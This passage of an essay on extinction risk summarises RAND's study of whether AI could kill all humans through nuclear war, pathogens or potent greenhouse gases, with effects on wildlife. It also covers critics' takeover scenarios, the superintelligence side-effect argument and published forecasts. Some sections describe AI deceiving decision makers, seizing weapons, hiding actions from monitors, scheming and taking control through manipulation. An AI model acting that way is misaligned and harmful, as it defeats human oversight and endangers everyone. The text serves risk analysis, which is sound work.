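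Enforcing any limit would also require a way to find violations. Existing disease monitoring methods detect only molecules of ordinary handedness, according to the Government Office for Science. Lewis Mackenzie and colleagues at the universities of Strathclyde and Durham have proposed fluorescent dyes that would give off a different kind of light when attached to mirror molecules, the Greek news site Newsbeast reports. They plan to test the method on safe organisms. It could help identify a mirror bacterium in a sample, but by the time one was found in a pond, it might be too late to remove it.

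## RAND's study of whether AI could cause human extinction

Most research on extinction by AI considers only people. For example, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025), a detailed study from RAND, examines whether AI could kill every human being. The study is still relevant to other species because one of its scenarios, a deliberate release of powerful greenhouse gases, would harm them at least as much as people.

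### The question and the method

Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains the approach in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

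RAND looked at nuclear war, disease and climate change. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis that AI could not cause human extinction, but finding none among these three would not prove it, since an AI might use some other method.

Extinction is also a very demanding standard. Vermeer writes that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Out of about 8.2 billion people, 8,000 survivors would be roughly one in a million.

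| Route | Main obstacle | RAND's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Too few weapons for so many scattered people | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | Communities that isolate themselves | Uncertain, but possible |
| Greenhouse gases | Making enough gas without anyone stopping it | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

### Why nuclear war would leave survivors

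RAND's team considered three ways AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government could give AI a part in the decision, an AI could take control of the weapons without permission, or it could deceive the people who decide, using propaganda about an enemy or manipulated technical data. Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports that the team concluded AI could not cause nuclear use "at present" because command systems have strict safeguards. This conclusion is easier to accept for a seizure of the weapons than for deception.

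The conclusion about extinction does not depend on those safeguards. Vermeer supposes that an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads at the places with the most to burn. They would still produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, since each would have to contaminate nearly 4,000 of the world's about 48 million square kilometres of agricultural land.

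Famine would probably kill far more people than the explosions. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites estimates of over 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and over 5 billion from one between Russia and the United States. The larger war would be the worst disaster in human history, but about 3 billion people would survive.

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health is more pessimistic than RAND. In October 2026 it listed nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI as the only two of its 17 threats with "extinction potential" this century, though it considers both unlikely, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. The commission argues that a nuclear famine would affect every region. RAND's argument that some people would survive is stronger, because a famine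 can reach every region without killing everyone in any of them, and some southern farmland might stay productive.

This depends on the size of today's arsenals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a catastrophic nuclear winter unlikely even after a full-scale war with present stockpiles, which is more optimistic than the simulations of the largest war suggest. It considers such a winter much more likely if rapid technological progress led states to build arsenals many times larger.

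### Pathogens and isolated communities

A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 820,000 alive, far more than the species would need to recover. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. They know of no credible account of how a natural pandemic alone could cause human extinction.

RAND's team thought a combination of designed pathogens could probably kill almost everyone it reached. But combining diseases helps an attacker less than multiplying their survival rates would suggest, because people on a remote island who escape one disease for lack of visitors would probably escape the other too. If survival were independent, two diseases that each killed 99.99% of people would leave only about 82 survivors.

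An AI would therefore have to find and kill the people who had cut themselves off. By then, most of those who run power stations and data centres would be dead, so the AI would need robots to do their jobs, or it might stop working before it could finish. The Los Angeles Times notes that in RAND's scenario people, not an autonomous AI, oversee and carry out the original attack.

The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk or rule it out. Other specialists have no firm answer either. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report one assessment that an engineered organism is extremely unlikely to cause extinction, and another, by the philosopher Toby Ord, that the chance is 1 in 30 over the coming century.

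A human disease would infect few other species. It would affect most wildlife mainly by wiping out people, which would end hunting and let forests grow back on farmland.

### The greenhouse-gas route

Vermeer's team concluded that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone even if AI accelerated it, because people could move as far as the poles. Making the planet uninhabitable would require much stronger greenhouse gases than carbon dioxide. Factories can make such gases on an industrial scale, and the gases stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes would be enough, which is less than the mass of plastic people produce in a year.

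RAND's report calls this a potential falsification of its hypothesis. But RAND also admits that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental, according to The Sociable.

A rough calculation suggests that this much gas would be disastrous, but that killing everyone might take more. Suppose somebody releases 300 million tonnes of a gas, and each tonne traps 10,000 times as much heat over a century as a tonne of carbon dioxide. That is equivalent to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 75 years of current emissions. Climate scientists expect roughly 0.45 °C of warming per trillion tonnes, which gives

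3 × 0.45 ≈ 1.4 °C.

With the strongest known greenhouse gas, about 25,000 times as powerful as carbon dioxide, the warming would be about 3.4 °C on top of existing warming. The long-term total would be somewhat higher because the gas lasts so long. People could still live in many places.

Feedbacks could make the warming much worse. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a model in which low clouds break up once carbon dioxide reaches 1,300 parts per million, about three times today's level, and the planet warms by another 8 °C. Strong greenhouse gases might trigger the same change, though the model is very uncertain. Vermeer's conclusion therefore seems to hold only if there is a feedback like this or the amount of gas is well above 300 million tonnes.

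#### How long it would take and who would notice

The time needed depends on the size of the industry. In the mid-1980s the world used about a million tonnes a year of CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. At that rate, making 300 million tonnes would take 300 years, or 30 years if the industry were ten times as large.

Raw materials would also limit production. The strongest greenhouse gases contain fluorine, and most industrial fluorine comes from a mineral called fluorspar. Mines produce roughly 10 million tonnes of fluorspar a year, about half of it fluorine by weight. If the gas were four-fifths fluorine, making 300 million tonnes of it would take nearly 50 years of the world's fluorspar output at the present rate. Mines, refineries and chemical plants on that scale would be very hard to hide, and other buyers of fluorine would notice the shortage.

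Scientists can also detect these gases in the air and work out where they come from. Dwortzan (2024), in *China-based emissions of three potent climate-warming greenhouse gases spiked in past decade*, describes how researchers traced two perfluorocarbons, which are very strong greenhouse gases, largely to aluminium production in western China. In 2018 other researchers reported that somebody was releasing around 13,000 tonnes of a banned CFC a year, and later studies traced much of it to eastern China.

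An AI might try to avoid detection by storing the gas and releasing it all at once. But if a secret industry made 10 million tonnes a year and only 1% leaked, the leaks would total 100,000 tonnes a year, more than seven times the CFC emissions that researchers noticed in 2018.

Detection does not guarantee that anyone will act. The Chinese perfluorocarbon emissions grew over a decade. But governments have a good precedent for acting. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) reports that countries have almost completely phased out nearly 100 fluorinated gases under a binding 1987 treaty. The treaty does not control perfluorocarbons.

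#### What it would do to other species

People could survive extreme heat better than wild plants and animals because they can build and cool shelters, store food and plan a move to the poles. Many wild species could not move fast enough to escape. Heat severe enough to kill the last people would almost certainly have already wiped out most large land animals and a great many plants. Even heat that some people survived could cause a mass extinction.

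UC San Diego's *New Climate Risk Classification Created to Account for Potential “Existential” Threats* describes the consequences of warming beyond 5 °C as unknown, with grave risks of species extinction. The Earth has not been that warm for at least 20 million years. The duration would matter as much as the temperature, because dormant seeds could outlast a nuclear winter but few could survive centuries of heat.

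Ancient warming events are an imperfect guide to warming caused by fluorinated gases. The end-Permian extinction combined warming with acidifying, oxygen-poor seas and took thousands of years. Fluorinated gases would not acidify the sea as carbon dioxide does, so corals and shellfish would face one less cause of death. But the warming could arrive within decades, leaving every species less time to adapt. Microbes and some deep-sea animals would probably survive.

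### Four capabilities and their warning signs

RAND's team concluded that an AI would need all four capabilities below to cause human extinction. The warning signs illustrate what progress towards each could look like.

| Capability | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|
| An objective to cause extinction | A model pursues mass harm in tests, or somebody trains one to do so |
| Control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants | Companies or armies let AI run these systems without a person who can stop it |
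| The ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection | A model hides its actions from the people who monitor it |
| The ability to keep going without human maintainers | Robots run power stations, mines and chip factories with no staff |

Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He notes that developers are already building more autonomous systems and have seen that some can scheme and deceive. Operating without people seems the furthest off. It would also be the easiest to notice, since a power station would have to run for months without staff.

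The chance of all four capabilities appearing could be much higher than multiplying their separate chances would suggest, because one capability can make another easier to gain. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be 1 in 10,000. But an AI that was good at deceiving people would find it easier to gain control of factories and have people build the robots it needed.

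Another group at RAND, which includes one of the study's authors, has since proposed three indicators of a different kind. Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) derive them in *The Ecology of AI Risk* from the models ecologists use for populations and ecosystems.

Vermeer opposes halting AI development because people value its benefits and a catastrophe from AI is highly uncertain. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict strong greenhouse gases and improve pandemic monitoring. These measures would also reduce dangers unrelated to AI. He also supports research on AI safety.

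### If an AI took control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that raises awareness of such dangers, thinks RAND asked the wrong question. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, it argues that an AI would have no reason to limit itself to three methods, and that conquerors rarely kill everyone they want to rule. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after Germany bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the population. An AI might need even less violence if it could manipulate the media or hire people with stolen money.

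Once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any period. This removes the main obstacle in RAND's pathogen scenario, because an isolated community that could hide from an epidemic for a few years might not escape a government that searched for it for a century. The AI could also rely on people to maintain the power stations until robots replaced them.

The Rotterdam comparison makes a takeover look easier than it would be. Germany already had an army in the Netherlands, while an AI would need soldiers, police or machines to enforce its rule. The Soviet Union lost more than 20 million people in the same war and did not surrender. The Dutch expected most of their population to survive the occupation, but people who knew that surrender meant extinction would have little reason to stop fighting, so an AI would have to hide its intentions or make resistance impossible.

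One reader objected that the post changed the standard for judging the study, because RAND had deliberately limited itself to techniques that could kill everyone, and losing control of an AI does not make nuclear weapons more lethal. This is a fair defence of the study, but it does not justify broad reassurance based on it. RAND's finding about nuclear war shows that people would survive the war, but not whether they could later remove an AI that had taken power.

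The critics have to show that an AI could gain control of the whole world and keep it. They concede that their scenario is speculative and that calculations can do little to settle it.

### Extinction as a side effect

RAND assumes that extinction would have to be the AI's objective. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject that assumption in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligent AI (far better than people at almost every mental task) would probably have goals that nobody intended, and would build more and more power plants, factories and computers to pursue them. It could destroy the conditions that people and other species need without hating any of them, much as a construction company destroys an ants' nest.

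Their institute holds a similar view in its policy work. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider catastrophe highly likely on the current course.

This argument is more directly about wildlife than anything in RAND's study, because the damage from industrial expansion would not depend on which species a pathogen can infect or on where people live. For waste heat to warm the Earth by 10 °C, industry would have to release about 12.5 watts per square metre, by the usual estimate of how the climate responds to heating. Over the whole surface that is about 6,400 trillion watts, or some 320 times as much power as humanity uses today. If the AI's industry started at humanity's present level, it would reach that level in a little over eight years if its power use doubled every year, or in nearly two centuries at 3% growth a year. Most of that energy would have to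 come from nuclear power or from space, since solar panels on the ground mainly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway.

Species would start to die out long before that, as factories replaced forests. A much smaller expansion could eliminate many of the species that live in only one place.

The argument needs several premises. Someone has to build a superintelligent AI, its goals have to differ from what its makers intended, and it has to seek more resources than it could get without destroying habitats. It must also be able to run an economy without people, and people must be unable to stop it.

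*Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, records three relevant objections, each from a single speaker. The objections are that a superintelligent AI might still depend on human infrastructure and die out if civilisation collapsed, that exterminating a whole species is extremely hard, and that the Earth may not have enough energy and materials for runaway expansion.

AI's dependence on people is the strongest of these objections for the near future, but it weakens as robots improve. The objection about energy is less convincing, because the 12.5 watts in the calculation are only about a twentieth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The objection that extermination is difficult applies more to people than to a frog species confined to one valley.

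An AI with even a weak interest in living things might also spare many other species, because leaving the tropical forests alone would slow a planet-wide industry only slightly. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that an AI with alien goals might have no such interest. Neither side can test its claim, because no such AI exists.

### What the published probabilities measure

The best-known comparison comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its participants were superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and specialists in each risk. The table gives their median answers alongside Ord's estimates from *The Precipice* (2020).

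| Who and when | Outcome | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | A tenth of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 4% | 2.1% |
| Specialists, 2022 | Same | 8% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 0.07% | 0.4% |
| Specialists, 2022 | Same | 0.55% | 3% |
| Ord, 2020 | Extinction or permanent loss of humanity's potential, within a century | About 0.1% | About 10% |

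Superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was more likely to cause extinction. Dividing their median forecasts for extinction by those for catastrophe suggests, very roughly, that 2% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with 18% of AI catastrophes. The low nuclear figure agrees with RAND's view that a nuclear war would leave survivors.

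The groups' estimates differ too much to treat any single figure as established. The forecasts also predate ChatGPT, so they don't account for AI progress since then. In a later study of nuclear risk, published in 2024, the institute used a lower threshold of 10 million deaths and an earlier date, 2045. Specialists gave a median probability of 5% and superforecasters 1%.

AI researchers tend to give higher estimates. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a survey of 2,778 of them in which between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something equally bad. These respondents know more than most people about AI, but not necessarily about epidemics or how quickly a factory can be built.

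Some recent warnings don't include a usable estimate of the chance of extinction. When Anthropic researchers warned in September 2026 that AI could kill off humanity in the next decade, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described the chance as "non-zero", which could mean one in ten or one in a billion. UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity* reports that the Lancet commission modelled how many years of healthy life people could lose to each threat by 2100, but that measures harm to people, not the chance that they die out.

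El Louadi (2025) calls the case for existential risk from AI a speculative hypothesis rather than a demonstrated probability, and he is right that nobody has demonstrated such a probability. He also says a financial bubble inflates the idea, but that is not evidence about what future systems could do.

There appears to be no published estimate of the chance that AI will cause a world war. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a review that covers AI in nuclear command, lists the lack of probabilistic estimates as a research gap. The tournament's figures cannot fill this gap, because a nuclear war that began with an AI error might count under nuclear war, AI or both. Adding or multiplying the two figures therefore would not give the chance of such a war.

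No comparable estimate seems to exist for AI and other species either. Kaiho's percentages are the share of animal species that would die out in a nuclear war, not the chance of such a war or of AI causing one. Forecasters could at least start with narrower questions, such as whether 1% of assessed bird species will die out within ten years of a war or an AI accident.
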